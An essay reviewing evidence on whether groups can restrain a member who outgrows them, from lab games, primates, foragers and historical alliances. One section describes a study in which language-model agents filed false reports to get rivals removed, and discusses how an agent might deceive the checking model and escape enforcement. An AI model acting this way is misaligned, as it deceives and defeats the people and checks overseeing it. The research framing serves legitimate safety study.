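In one ten-period group with punishment, a single member ended with all the wealth. But the median Gini coefficient in these games was 0.03, so in most groups nobody was far ahead at the end. Some of these groups were equal only because they had destroyed everything they owned. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that members of groups that rely on peer punishment may ruin each other than that one of them will become too strong to punish.

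### AI agents that report each other

Groups of people in a laboratory seldom include someone who sets out to misuse enforcement. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested such misuse with language-model agents in three simulated settings. Marketing agents competed for users' votes on social media, chatbots competed to give the preferred answer, and fishing agents shared a lake whose fish population could collapse.

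Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the first two settings and 4 to 20 in the third. All agents received rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report others for breaking them. Half were good agents, which tended to comply, and the other half were bad agents of one of two kinds. Some had extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Others were instructed to win at all costs, in some cases with hints or direct orders to misuse the reports.

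Under the simplest rule, a single report removed an agent permanently. The agents with harmful training broke the norms more often, and in the social media and chatbot settings they also competed by filing many false reports against rivals. Nobody had trained or told them to do this. The rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

The same agents reported mostly real violations in the fishing setting. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, because an agent that takes too many fish harms every other agent, including selfish ones. This resembles the models in which a selfish member enforces a rule because it benefits when others obey. But agents instructed to win at all costs made false reports in the fishing setting, which removed most of the agents within three rounds.

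Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other rules. The first uses a small language model to check each report before removing anyone. The second also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report. The other two track each agent's reliability, which they calculate as

(2 + accurate reports) / (3 + accurate reports + false reports).

A new agent therefore starts with a reliability of 2/3. When agents report someone, their reliabilities are added together, and the checker examines the accused only if the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. After three false reports, an agent's reliability is 1/3, so it takes two such agents.

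An agent can exploit this formula by mixing accurate and false reports. If it files one accurate report for every two false ones, its reliability stays near 1/3 indefinitely. The last rule prevents this by penalizing each additional false report more heavily. If the first false report counts as three, the second counts as six and the third as nine. Three false reports then reduce a new agent's reliability to 2/21, and it takes seven such agents to trigger a check. If an agent keeps filing a fixed proportion of false reports, its reliability falls towards zero.

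The table shows how well each rule separated agents that broke the norms from those that did not. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns cover bad agents with harmful training, and the last covers all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
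| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 to 3.14 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 to 5.07 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 to 6.83 |
| Track reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 to 7.65 |
| Track reliability, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 to 4.47 |

Escalating penalties were the safest choice, with the first or second highest score in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false reporters worked best when bad agents had direct orders to misuse the reports, because those agents filed so many. But it also removed good agents who had made an honest mistake, and in the chatbot setting it did worse than chance. A group might accept this risk if it knows what kind of misuse to expect, but otherwise it has more reason to use escalating penalties.

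These results support using an agent's whole record instead of judging each report separately. They also show that enforcement can fail before any agent becomes stronger than the others, since the bad agents had no more power than the good ones. Increasing the number of agents from 16 to 64 did not significantly change the rate of false reports.

The weak point is the checker, which was far smaller than the models it checked because Ye and Steinhardt considered a large one too expensive to use at scale. They acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could target the checker directly, which they did not simulate. If an agent's false reports passed the check, they would count as accurate. Three such reports would have raised the agent's reliability from 0.67 to 0.83, so the record meant to expose it would make its next accusation more credible. An agent might outgrow this kind of enforcement by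 becoming better at deception, without gaining any ability to resist removal.

More capable agents may also be less willing to cooperate. Ye and Steinhardt cite a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, *Corrupted by reasoning*, in which language models played a public goods game and could sanction each other. Models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less than other models. If this also holds outside such games, a group should not expect better reasoners to support its institutions more.

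### Penalties that nobody can resist

In all these experiments, the experimenters guarantee that penalties take effect. Their software deducts every fine that the rules allow, and a player cannot hide earnings, bribe the punisher or stop the others from acting. Ye and Steinhardt's platform can remove any agent immediately, whatever that agent has achieved. Participants can make punishment expensive or misuse the rules, but none can grow strong enough to abolish them.

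The experiments therefore provide evidence about how long a group takes to establish enforcement, but very little about how long a member takes to grow too strong for it. Even in Gächter and colleagues' growing groups, a token spent on punishment removes 3 tokens, however rich the target is. After five periods in the earlier calculation, the three contributors can take all of the free-rider's wealth by spending 51 percent of their own. If the free-rider could use some of its gains to halve the effect of each punishment, the contributors would need to spend 101 percent.

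## Observations of animal groups and small-scale societies

Outside the laboratory, the target of punishment can bite, flee or kill the punisher. Observations of primates and foraging peoples include these risks, but the observers rarely saw enforcement begin.

### How often subordinates join forces

In *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, Ihara (2024) collected 19 sets of observations on coalitions among male primates. Most such coalitions form when a male joins a fight between two others and helps one of them. A coalition is called revolutionary if both allies rank below their target, conservative if both rank above it, and bridging if one ranks above and one below.

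| Species | Coalitions observed | Revolutionary |
|---|---|---|
| Assamese macaques | 99 | 5 (5%) |
| Bonnet macaques | 1,188 | 159 (13%) |
| Barbary macaques, six samples | 704 | 174 (8% to 58% per sample) |
| Rhesus macaques, three samples | 69 | 17 (3% to 56% per sample) |
| Vervet monkeys | 62 | 28 (45%) |
| Chimpanzees, Mahale | 19 | 5 (26%) |
| Chimpanzees, Taï | 13 | 8 (62%) |

Across all 19 samples, 18 percent of coalitions (425 of 2,402) were revolutionary, meaning that males united against a stronger one, while almost half were conservative, meaning that they helped to keep a weaker one down. Samples from the same species differed about as much as samples from different species, so species alone does not determine what subordinates do.

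These counts probably overstate how often the strongest male faced a coalition, because two low-ranking males who attack a mid-ranking male also form a revolutionary coalition. The counts do not show who won.

### Why the weak often help the strong

Ihara's model explains why subordinates might side with a stronger male. Two of three males fight, and the third can help either of them or stay out. The combined strength of allies is s times the sum of their individual strengths, where s measures how well they work together. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength in the fight. Winners gain b, each loser suffers a loss of c, and k is the ratio c/b.

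If each winner gets the full gain, as when males fight over future rank, the third male always does better with the stronger ally. The same is true if allies split the gain equally. Revolutionary coalitions appear only if allies divide the gain in proportion to their strength, because a strong ally then takes most of it. Even then, two allies must fight more than 1 + 2k times as well as their separate strengths suggest, where k is the loss from defeat divided by the gain from victory. If k is a fifth, they must fight more than 1.4 times as well.

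The condition also depends on how strong the strongest male is. Suppose the other two have a strength of almost exactly 1 each and the strongest has x. By Ihara's equations, the weaker two support each other only if

s > 1 + k × (x + 2).

With s = 2 and k = 0.2, the weak males stop joining forces against the strong one when x reaches 3, even though together they would still win 57 percent of their fights against him. A weak male who helps the strong one instead wins 89 percent of the time, and a quarter of the gain from that alliance is worth as much to him as half of the less certain gain from allying with the other weak male. If x doubled every year from 1, the weak males' coalition would dissolve after 19 months, five months before the strong male could match it in a fight.

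Here, each weak member sees the danger and would probably win, but gets a better offer from the other side. In the bargaining models, members instead fail because they attack too early, miss the danger or wait for each other.

The model has little empirical support so far. Ihara knew of no study designed to test its predictions, and noted that two earlier models, both with fully informed and rational players, gave different predictions about which coalitions would form. In crested macaques, where winning coalitions tend to improve their members' rank, 88 percent of coalitions were conservative or bridging. This is roughly what the model predicts for contests over rank, although it predicts no revolutionary coalitions.

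### The strongest members as police

In some primate groups, the strongest members enforce the peace. For *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005) watched 84 captive pigtailed macaques for 156 hours and recorded 447 policing interventions, in which a third party stepped into a fight without taking sides. Of these, 189 stopped the fight or made it milder. Three adult males and the highest-ranking female carried out 138 of those 189.

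Policing was also safer for powerful animals. Flack and colleagues measured an animal's power by counting how often others bared their teeth at it in submission during peaceful moments, and how many animals did so. The top male scored 1,100, while the average was 81. He was not 14 times as strong as the others, so the score reflects how strongly they expected him to win. Animals with such high scores met almost no aggression when they intervened.

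To find out what this policing did for the group, Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) shut the three males indoors for ten hours at a time, on randomly chosen days about two weeks apart. Their paper, *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, reported more conflict and aggression on those days, and less friendly contact and reconciliation. The rank order seemed stable, as subordinates started fewer fights with their superiors than usual. The group did not suffer these harms when keepers removed a low-ranking female because of illness.

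Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, examined how the same removals affected social ties. Removing three males also removes their ties, so the researchers left those ties out when measuring the ordinary days used for comparison. When the males were away, the remaining animals had fewer grooming and play partners, and fewer indirect ties through those partners. They also sat more often near the companions of their companions, but the number of animals they sat in contact with did not clearly change.

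Nobody else took over the policing while the males were away. This suggests that a group can come to depend on its strongest members for enforcement, but ten hours is too short to show whether the others would have organised a replacement within weeks or months.

The experiment also does not show that anyone could restrain the males. They policed fights among the others, much as the powerful members in Eldakar and colleagues' model punish everyone but themselves. The keepers replaced the group's adult males about every four years, which limited how long the males held their position.

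Similar policing occurs in some other species, but not all. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2012), in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, report that only the two highest-ranking males in one chimpanzee group arbitrated fights. Among rhesus and long-tailed macaques, where power seems more evenly spread, interventions by high-ranking animals reportedly make fights worse. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* therefore suggests that policing may stabilise groups only where power is as unequal as it is among pigtailed macaques.

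A simple model by Flack and colleagues implies that conflict does the most harm, on average, when power is moderately unequal. As inequality grows, the average harm first rises because fights between unequal opponents do more damage. It falls again once a few members are so powerful that they can stop fights with little harm to themselves. If this holds more widely, a group with a member who is gaining power might see conflict increase and then decline. The decline would look like successful enforcement even if it began just as that member became impossible to punish.

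### Followers who dominate their leaders

Many small human societies have no dominant individual. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm, Barclay and colleagues (1993) argue that followers achieve this on purpose, whereas anthropologists had long attributed it to circumstances, such as a nomadic life in which nobody can accumulate much. The article surveys the followers' methods, which range from ridicule and disobedience to deserting, expelling or killing a leader. Boehm called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers together dominate anyone who tries to lead by force.

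Killing is the clearest test of whether a group can punish its strongest member. A !Kung community in southern Africa may execute "extremely aggressive men". Aboriginal Australians in parts of Arnhem Land killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them, and the Iliaura handed a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to another group's vengeance party. Among the Yaruro of South America, a chief was killed for making his own deals with outsiders, which may have given him power that the others lacked.

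Boehm and colleagues point out that a community can easily kill a man who has no bodyguards or loyal police. Among the Hadza of East Africa, a single person can do so by stealth at little risk, as Hobbes supposed. Killing him is harder in societies with blood feuds, where his clan may retaliate. Enforcement there depends on who acts as well as how many, because his own clan can execute him without starting a feud.

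These cases show that such killings happened, but not how often attempts to stop a strongman succeeded. The survey examined how egalitarian societies stay egalitarian. A community whose strongman survived such an attempt might have become a chiefdom, and so would not have been a typical case to include. Motives are also uncertain. Boehm set aside the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because their ethnographer doubted that they were deliberately choosing aggressive people. The equality in these societies is mostly among adult men, so it is weak evidence of whether they protected women or the young.

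Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue more broadly that the small nomadic bands that survived to be studied are a poor guide to human prehistory, because people in richer environments could settle in larger and less equal communities. Foragers on the Pacific Northwest Coast of North America, for example, had hereditary nobles and slaves. So foraging alone does not prevent domination, and where followers in a band dominate their leaders, this may be partly because there is little to store or seize.

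### Weapons, gossip and the option to leave

A spear or a poisoned arrow lets a weak person kill a strong one, and a sleeping man is vulnerable however strong he is. In the token game's terms, weapons raise e, the loss that each unit of punishment inflicts. They can also make joining a coalition less dangerous, because its members don't have to wrestle the target.

Language helps people find out who else resents a bully before they confront him. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, simulated this for a band with 15 males. Each has a dominance score that combines his drive to dominate, his ability to do so and his resentment of being dominated. A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by

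g / (1 + (N/150)²),

where N is its size and g measures how well gossip holds coalitions together. The second part lowers the score of large coalitions, since keeping up with many people takes time. Individuals join a coalition only if this raises both its score and their own standing.

At low values of g, one male dominates. From about 0.15, a coalition of all 15 sometimes outranks him, and above about 0.35 it always does. The change is sudden, as in the alliance model of Gavrilets and colleagues. The coalition includes the top male, so it outranks him when the multiplier g exceeds his share of everyone's combined score. The upper threshold therefore implies that no male in this run scored more than about seven times the average of the others.

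Calmettes and Weiss also tested free-riding by multiplying each possible coalition's score by a random number between 0 and 1. Equality still emerged, at a g of 0.18 instead of 0.15. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every 15-member coalition that formed had a multiplier above 0.95. The modeled groups could keep trying new combinations until they found one with almost no free-riding, which real groups may not have time to do.

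Under the formula, such a coalition also becomes weaker once it grows too large. If everyone is equally strong and g is 0.5, a coalition of 15 has the strength of about 7 individuals and one of 150 has the strength of about 38, but one of 1,000 has the strength of only 11. A large society would need officials, records or some other substitute for gossip, and whoever controls these may in turn become too strong to punish.

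It is unclear whether weapons or equality came first. Some accounts attribute the collapse of physical dominance to weapons, but Calmettes and Weiss predict from their simulations that people could adopt tools as weapons only once they were already egalitarian. The strengths in their model are assumed, so it cannot settle the order.

Followers who can leave can resist a leader without fighting. A leader whom everyone deserts has nobody to command, as in the network models where visitors avoid a bully. Nomads lose little by leaving if there is usable land elsewhere and another band will take them in.

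### A natural cap on strength

All of these groups have an advantage over a group in which one member keeps getting stronger. One animal or forager may be a few times as strong as another, but bodies stop growing. If the strongest man is three times as strong as the average man and strengths add up, four average men are together stronger than he is, even if they take years to agree to act. As long as he relies on his body alone, he will never outgrow the coalition.

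In Calmettes and Weiss's simulation, a member's dominance peaks at age 25 and falls to zero at 50, so a band that cannot remove a bully can wait for him to weaken. Waiting would be a mistake if the member did not weaken with age.

In the same simulation, the coalition became permanently dominant when g was 0.5. By the formula, it would have lost this position to a male who scored about 14 times the average of the others, twice the limit of seven. No male could go from seven to 14, but an agent whose strength doubled every year would do so in a year.

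The observations are therefore useful evidence about what makes individuals join a coalition and how they punish a stronger opponent who can hurt them. They are poor evidence that a group will organise in time, because individual physical strength is limited, and a group can still punish a strong member after a long delay. The macaques' submission signals suggest that power may not be limited in the same way, since differences in power can be far larger than differences in strength when others defer to an animal.

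### When surplus removes the cap

Stored food lets a person gain power through other people. A leader who controls a granary can feed guards, who make him harder to assassinate. He can also pass the store to an heir, so his death no longer returns the group to rough equality.

Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership and despotism*, asked how despots could arise among people able to resist coercion. In their model, individuals can prefer groups with or without a leader, and leaders differ in how much they keep for themselves. People at first accept leaders voluntarily because a leader helps them coordinate work that produces a surplus, such as building an irrigation system.

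The surplus then lets groups with leaders grow and crowd out the leaderless groups nearby. Followers can no longer return to a leaderless group, and if they would also lose resources by moving, leaders can take more without driving them away. Suppose a follower produces 16 units under a leader and could have 10 in a leaderless group. The leader can take up to 6 before the follower does better by leaving. If moving uses up 4 units, the limit rises to 10. If the leaderless groups have also disappeared and the follower could get only 5 units elsewhere, minus the 4 for moving, the limit rises to 15.

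A leader in this sequence can overcome the group's enforcement without using force. Members have good reason to accept each early step, and the leader might break no rules as members lose their alternatives. Ridicule and desertion would work best during the voluntary stage, when the leader is still useful and has given members little reason to use either.

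## Historical cases in which one member outgrew the rest or was stopped

In the fifth century BCE, Greek cities around the Aegean voluntarily accepted Athens as their leader and paid for a fleet to protect them. Athens later used that fleet to stop them from leaving the alliance. The states of ancient China, the chieftains of medieval Iceland and the German Confederation also failed to restrain members that were growing stronger. European states nearly failed against Napoleonic France, but eventually stopped it.

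| Group | Growing member | Who enforced the rules | When it outweighed all the others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delian League, from 478 BCE | Athens | The members, led by Athens | At sea, by about 440 BCE |
| Chinese states, 656–221 BCE | Qin | Temporary alliances | About 257 BCE |
| Icelandic Commonwealth, 930–1262 | A few families | Whoever won a case in court | No single family did |
| German Confederation, 1815–1866 | Prussia | Members' troops, after a vote | Never, in population |
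| European states, 1792–1815 | France | Temporary alliances | Never |

Only Athens and Qin became stronger than everyone else combined. In Iceland and Germany, enforcement failed before any member grew that strong, because the coalitions that formed were too weak to stop the growing members.

### A fleet that the allies paid for

Athens and its allies founded the Delian League after the Greeks had driven off a Persian invasion. Athens decided which members supplied ships and which paid money. Thucydides, the Athenian general whose history is the main source, put the first year's assessment at 460 talents, which many historians think is too high. At a drachma a day each, one talent paid a warship's crew of 200 for about a month, so 460 talents would have paid the crews of 57 ships for eight months.

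The allies had once had the means to match Athens. According to the historian Herodotus, cities of the eastern Aegean that later joined the League sent 353 warships against Persia in 494 BCE. Athens had about 200 in 480. Persia won the battle in 494, so these cities may have had fewer ships by the time the League began.

Most of Athens's allies in the Delian League came to prefer paying money to serving in its campaigns. Thucydides blamed them for their own weakness, because their money enlarged the Athenian fleet while they lost the ships and experience needed to revolt. Naxos tried to leave around 470 BCE and Thasos in 465. Athens besieged both, forced them back into the League and took Thasos's fleet.

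By 440 BCE, Samos, Chios and Lesbos were the only allies of Athens that still had fleets. Samos then revolted with 70 ships, 20 of them transports. Athens sent 160 ships over the course of the war, and Chios and Lesbos sent another 55 to help Athens. If those 55 had fought for Samos, the three islands would have had 125 ships against 160. The comparison is rough, since they and Athens may not have sent every ship they had, but it suggests that even a united revolt would by then have started with fewer ships than Athens.

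In 428 BCE, envoys from Mytilene, the largest city on Lesbos, asked Sparta for help against Athens and explained why Athens' allies had not resisted it sooner. In Thucydides' version of their speech, the Delian League had too many voting members to agree on a common defence. Athens had also led the stronger allies against the weaker ones first, so the last few had nobody left to join. The envoys had a motive to excuse their city's past cooperation, but the order of events fits their account, because Naxos, Thasos, Samos and Mytilene all fought Athens at different times.

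Some historians put more weight on divisions inside the allied cities. Athens often supported democratic factions, and many poorer citizens may have preferred Athenian control to rule by their own wealthy families. When the leaders of besieged Mytilene armed the common people, the people threatened to surrender the city unless they received food. Hunger could explain this threat as well as support for Athens could. But Samos, where a popular uprising had overthrown the wealthy in 412, stayed loyal to Athens when other large allies left. If many people in these cities wanted Athens to stay, the lack of a united revolt was only partly a failure to coordinate.

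Sparta had secretly promised to attack Athens during the siege of Thasos, but an earthquake and a revolt at home prevented the attack. Large allies left in 412, after Athens had lost most of its fleet on an expedition to Sicily. With Persian money, Sparta supported them and defeated Athens in 404, 74 years after the League began. So outside powers eventually stopped Athens, but only after it had greatly weakened itself.

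### Alliances against Qin

The Chinese states had no common enforcement institution, but for three centuries their alliances partly served as one. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, describes six failed attempts at domination by five states before Qin's. Alliances checked Chu in 656 and 632 BCE. Other states failed because they expanded too far or split internally.

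Qin was one of the weaker powers until it began a series of reforms in 356 BCE. It gave land to all registered men, taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them. It rewarded soldiers with land and honours for victories and punished desertion harshly. A hierarchy of officials reached down to individual households. Qin took much of this from earlier reforms in other states, especially Wei, but applied it more thoroughly.

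By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE, and 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221. Other states responded to those 51 wars with only eight alliances. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three defeated Qin but did not stop its rise.

The six other leading states also fought each other in at least 27 of the 95 wars. For most of this time, it wasn't obvious that Qin was the main danger. Qi, an eastern state, was the leading power from 341 BCE, and Qin caught up with it only in 288. Qin then helped turn the others against Qi, and an alliance crushed it in 284. In the coalition models, members may spare the strongest because they fear the next strongest. In this case, they removed Qi and left themselves exposed to Qin, which was stronger.

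Hui considers Qin an unmistakable threat from 284 BCE. By 257, it held about half the territory of all the states, and the other six combined could no longer match it. They therefore had 99 years to act after the reforms began, but only 27 after the danger became clear. Several of them were also too weak to do much by 284. Qin had destroyed the best troops of Han and Wei in 293.

Zhao was the only state still able to resist Qin alone, but it agreed to peace in 279 BCE, which left Qin free to seize the western half of Chu. Zhao fought only when Qin attacked it in 262. After two years of stalemate, Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have Zhao's capable commander dismissed, and Zhao suffered a crushing defeat.

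Qin could still be defeated after 257 BCE. Ten years later, an alliance under a Wei general drove its forces back to the Yellow River. It was the only alliance against Qin with a unified command. Qin bribed officials to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, the king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Good coordination could apparently still make up for being weaker, but a coalition with a single commander is also easy to disable. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered the six states one at a time.

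Perhaps disunity mattered less than Qin's reforms, and a better-organised state would have won whatever the others did. Qin won 47 of the 51 great-power wars it started, and Hui herself calls such reforms the most important mechanism. But Qin won so often partly because it chose when to fight, often invading states that were already at war with each other. Hui doubts that geography or weapons explain the outcome, because China also had mountains and great rivers, and ancient weapons did not obviously favour conquest more than artillery did. We can't tell from one case how Qin would have fared against neighbours who cooperated.

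### Chieftaincies for sale

The Icelandic Commonwealth had laws, courts and a national assembly, the Althing, but no king, army or police. A court could declare a man an outlaw, but the winner of the case and his friends had to drive him out or kill him themselves. This peer punishment depended on no defendant being much stronger than his accusers.

From the 960s, there were about 39 chieftaincies. A farmer had to follow a chieftain but could choose which one and leave a bad one. But a chieftaincy was private property, so its holder could sell it, share it or give it away, and no law prevented one man from collecting several. From 1097, a church tax gave chieftains who owned churches more income.

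By the early thirteenth century, about six families held most of Iceland's chieftaincies. In districts where one family held all of them, farmers no longer had much choice of leader. The families had acquired the chieftaincies over generations, and each purchase was legal, so there was never a violation to punish. A limit on how many chieftaincies one person could hold might have prevented this, but chieftains who hoped to acquire more would have had to agree to it.

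The families did combine against one of their own. Sturla Sighvatsson, who had promised to bring Iceland under the Norwegian king, was close to dominating the country in 1238. He captured a rival, Gizurr Thorvaldsson, and released him after Gizurr swore to obey him. Gizurr broke the oath, joined another chieftain and killed Sturla in battle that summer.

The coalition had stopped the most dangerous man, but this did not restore the old system. The victors kept their territories, and the chieftaincies that had given him his power remained concentrated among the men who replaced him. Within ten years, Sturla's brother had defeated his main opponents and controlled most of Iceland. The king of Norway called him away in 1250 and made Gizurr an earl in 1258. Gizurr helped bring about Iceland's submission to the king, which leaders agreed to district by district between 1262 and 1264.

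Norwegian intervention also explains part of the outcome. King Hákon recruited leading Icelanders as his followers from about 1220, exploited their feuds, and acquired some of their chieftaincies. Without him, the civil war might have ended with an Icelandic ruler or in a stalemate. But families had been accumulating chieftaincies well before 1220, so Norway's role explains who ended up ruling Iceland better than it explains why so few people held power by then.

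### A vote that came too late

The German Confederation had a more formal way to punish members. An assembly of envoys in Frankfurt could order other members' troops to enforce its decisions. Austria and Prussia each had to supply three of the federal army's ten corps, Bavaria one, and the smaller states the other three. On paper, either great power would face seven corps if it broke the rules alone, but both had armies much larger than the three corps they had to supply.

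The system restrained Prussia once, in 1850, when Prussia was trying to form its own union of German states and opposed federal intervention in Hesse-Kassel. Austria and its German allies mobilised, Russia supported them, and Prussia gave way without a war.

In the following years, Prussia gained from industrial growth and from its leading role in a customs union that excluded Austria. It enlarged its army, moved troops quickly by rail, and armed them with rifles they could load while lying down. *Power and Resilience in Asia* (Jaishankar, 2014) uses Prussia as an example of miscalculation, because planners in Vienna and Paris badly underestimated its power in the 1860s.

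On 14 June 1866, after Prussia had sent troops into Holstein, the German Confederation's assembly passed an Austrian motion to mobilise against it, with nine of the 17 votes. Prussia declared the Confederation at an end and, two days later, invaded Saxony, Hanover and Hesse-Kassel. It defeated the main Austrian army and its Saxon allies at Königgrätz on 3 July, 19 days after the vote. If a sanction takes weeks to organise, it cannot deter a member that can win before the others are ready.

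Prussia had fewer people than the Austrian Empire, about 19 million to 35 million, but it won partly by keeping its opponents apart. An alliance with Italy forced Austria to keep an army in the south. Hanover's army fought alone and surrendered. In western Germany, about 50,000 Prussians defeated two federal corps with nearly twice as many men, because the corps never joined forces. Fighting opponents separately lets a strong agent overcome the advantage that numbers have under the square rule.

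Some historians would call the war of 1866 a contest between two great powers rather than a failure of enforcement. The Confederation had always depended on agreement between Austria and Prussia, and on this view the assembly's vote against Prussia was a diplomatic move by Austria. The vote's narrow majority supports this view, as does the 1850 mobilisation's dependence on Austria and Russia. Russia stayed neutral in 1866, partly because Austria had turned against it during the Crimean War. The Confederation may therefore have been no stronger as an institution in 1850 than in 1866, and only luckier to have Russian support.

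### Why the last coalition against France succeeded

France fought five coalitions before a sixth forced Napoleon from power. Britain belonged to all six, so the table lists only the main continental members.

| Years | Main continental members | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1792–1797 | Austria, Prussia, Spain | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia | Russia left, then France defeated Austria |
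| 1805 | Austria, Russia | France defeated both at Austerlitz |
| 1806–1807 | Prussia, Russia | France defeated Prussia, then Russia |
| 1809 | Austria | France defeated Austria |
| 1813–1814 | Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden | Napoleon abdicated |

The other states never lacked resources. Political scientists and historians disagree about why these states took so long to use them. Rosecrance and Lo, relying largely on the historian Paul Schroeder, argued in 1996 that Napoleon's combination of threats and rewards led states to hide or to join him. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replied that states usually gave up only after France had beaten them. In seven of the ten departures he lists, the state had just suffered losses, defeat, invasion or occupation.

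His list is somewhat unreliable. He dates Austerlitz to 1806 instead of 1805, and Prussia's first departure to 1793, two years before Prussia made peace. Prussia also had another reason to leave, since it wanted troops for the partition of Poland. He himself attributes one departure to a quarrel over Poland and another to a Russian tsar who disliked Britain. Still, rewards alone don't easily explain the pattern, because the same states kept rejoining coalitions once they had recovered.

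The two accounts are closer than they seem. In Whiteneck's model, a continental state joins a coalition only if Britain is actively committed to it. A state that expects to face France alone has good reason to hide, whether or not France offers it anything. In most of the early coalitions, members did end up fighting France one at a time. Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805, and France captured a large Austrian army at Ulm before the Russians arrived. Austria then stayed out when Prussia fought in 1806.

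Britain gradually took on more of the cost of fighting France. Its subsidies to allies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–1812, and from 1808 it kept an army in Spain and Portugal. By Whiteneck's count, Britain was at war with France for 22 years, Austria for 13 and Prussia for eight. Britain's willingness to pay others to fight made second-order free-riding less harmful, but the subsidies did not prevent Austria's defeats in 1805 and 1809.

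The turning point was Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. Hui notes that he took about 600,000 troops, half of them from allies, and lost most of the force. Prussia and then Austria changed sides in 1813, with armies he had allowed them to keep or rebuild. The coalition's commanders agreed to avoid battle with Napoleon himself and attack his marshals, so he could no longer defeat the coalition's armies one at a time. At Leipzig that October, more than 300,000 coalition troops defeated fewer than 200,000 of his.

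In March 1814, the four main powers allied against Napoleon each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. This made separate peaces, which had ended the earlier coalitions, less likely. When Napoleon escaped from exile and landed in France on 1 March 1815, the allies declared him an outlaw on 13 March and defeated him at Waterloo in June. The first effective coalition had taken about 20 years to form, but the second took less than two weeks because the allies were still meeting in Vienna when he returned.

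Overexpansion explains at least part of Napoleon's defeat, since Prussia and Austria might not have changed sides without the disaster in Russia. Hui answers that a state trying to dominate everyone must eventually attack those who have stayed neutral or cooperated, so Napoleon could not have stopped in time. That may be true of a ruler seeking universal rule, but one content to dominate western Europe could have kept his army out of Russia.

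Hui also compares France with Qin. France's revolutionary changes made it an obvious danger early on, whereas Qin's reforms resembled those of its neighbours. France had about 25 million people, more than all the Warring States together, yet it relied on foreign troops who could desert it. Qin raised 600,000 soldiers against Chu from its own population. Qin also killed large numbers of defeated soldiers, which kept its rivals from recovering. Europe's coalitions got several chances to defeat France partly because France left its defeated opponents able to fight again.

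### A test across many state systems

These five cases include one success, but they were not chosen to be representative. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) took a more systematic approach, using eight sets of cases covering more than 2,000 years to test the theory that states prevent any one of them from becoming dominant. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), explains that scholars developed this theory from modern European history, so European evidence alone could not show that it applied elsewhere.

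The book covers Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Chinese states, the Americas before and after European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Its editors classify a system as balanced if it has two or more leading powers, and as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. They also count how many decades each kind lasted, using a larger dataset that covers most of recorded international history.

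The editors count an alliance as balancing only if its purpose is to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. A state that helps such a power against a local rival counts as joining the stronger side. Building up one's own strength, including by copying the leading state's methods, can also count as balancing. The researchers looked at both outcomes and behaviour, because states might try to balance and still fail.

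One state repeatedly came to dominate the others, and Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that their findings contradict any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. The book gives several reasons why balancing can fail. States leave it to others, disagree about who poses the greatest threat, or accept a bribe from the rising power. Conquest also strengthens a state that can govern and tax what it conquers, so each victory makes the next one easier, as it did for Qin.

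The results depend on where the researchers draw a system's boundaries. Rome dominated the Mediterranean but never controlled the Parthian Empire to the east. Kaufman and colleagues count Rome's system as hierarchical anyway, because otherwise no empire would qualify. This choice is more useful for studying enforcement within a group, because Parthia's independence did little to protect a Greek city under Roman rule.

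The test is also better evidence about improvised coalitions than about institutions. Kaufman and colleagues found no important international organisations in these ancient systems, so we can't tell from their cases how a standing body with money and troops would have performed.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticized the study in the same journal in 2009, and Wohlforth and colleagues replied. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and agreed with the study that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. But he distinguished the claim that states try to balance from the claim that a balance results. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, published on Duck of Minerva, he added that a weak version of the theory could survive if it stopped predicting that balancing would succeed.

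Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, defended the theory for Europe. They found that over the last five centuries, European states often formed coalitions against the strongest land power, but much less often against the strongest sea power. Coalitions against the strongest sea power became fewer and smaller as power at sea became more concentrated. They attribute this to sea powers being more interested in markets than in other great powers' territory. On this account, a member can grow very strong without provoking a coalition if the others don't expect an attack. Athens shows the risk of assuming that a sea power won't attack, since its allies were mostly islands and ports that a fleet could blockade.

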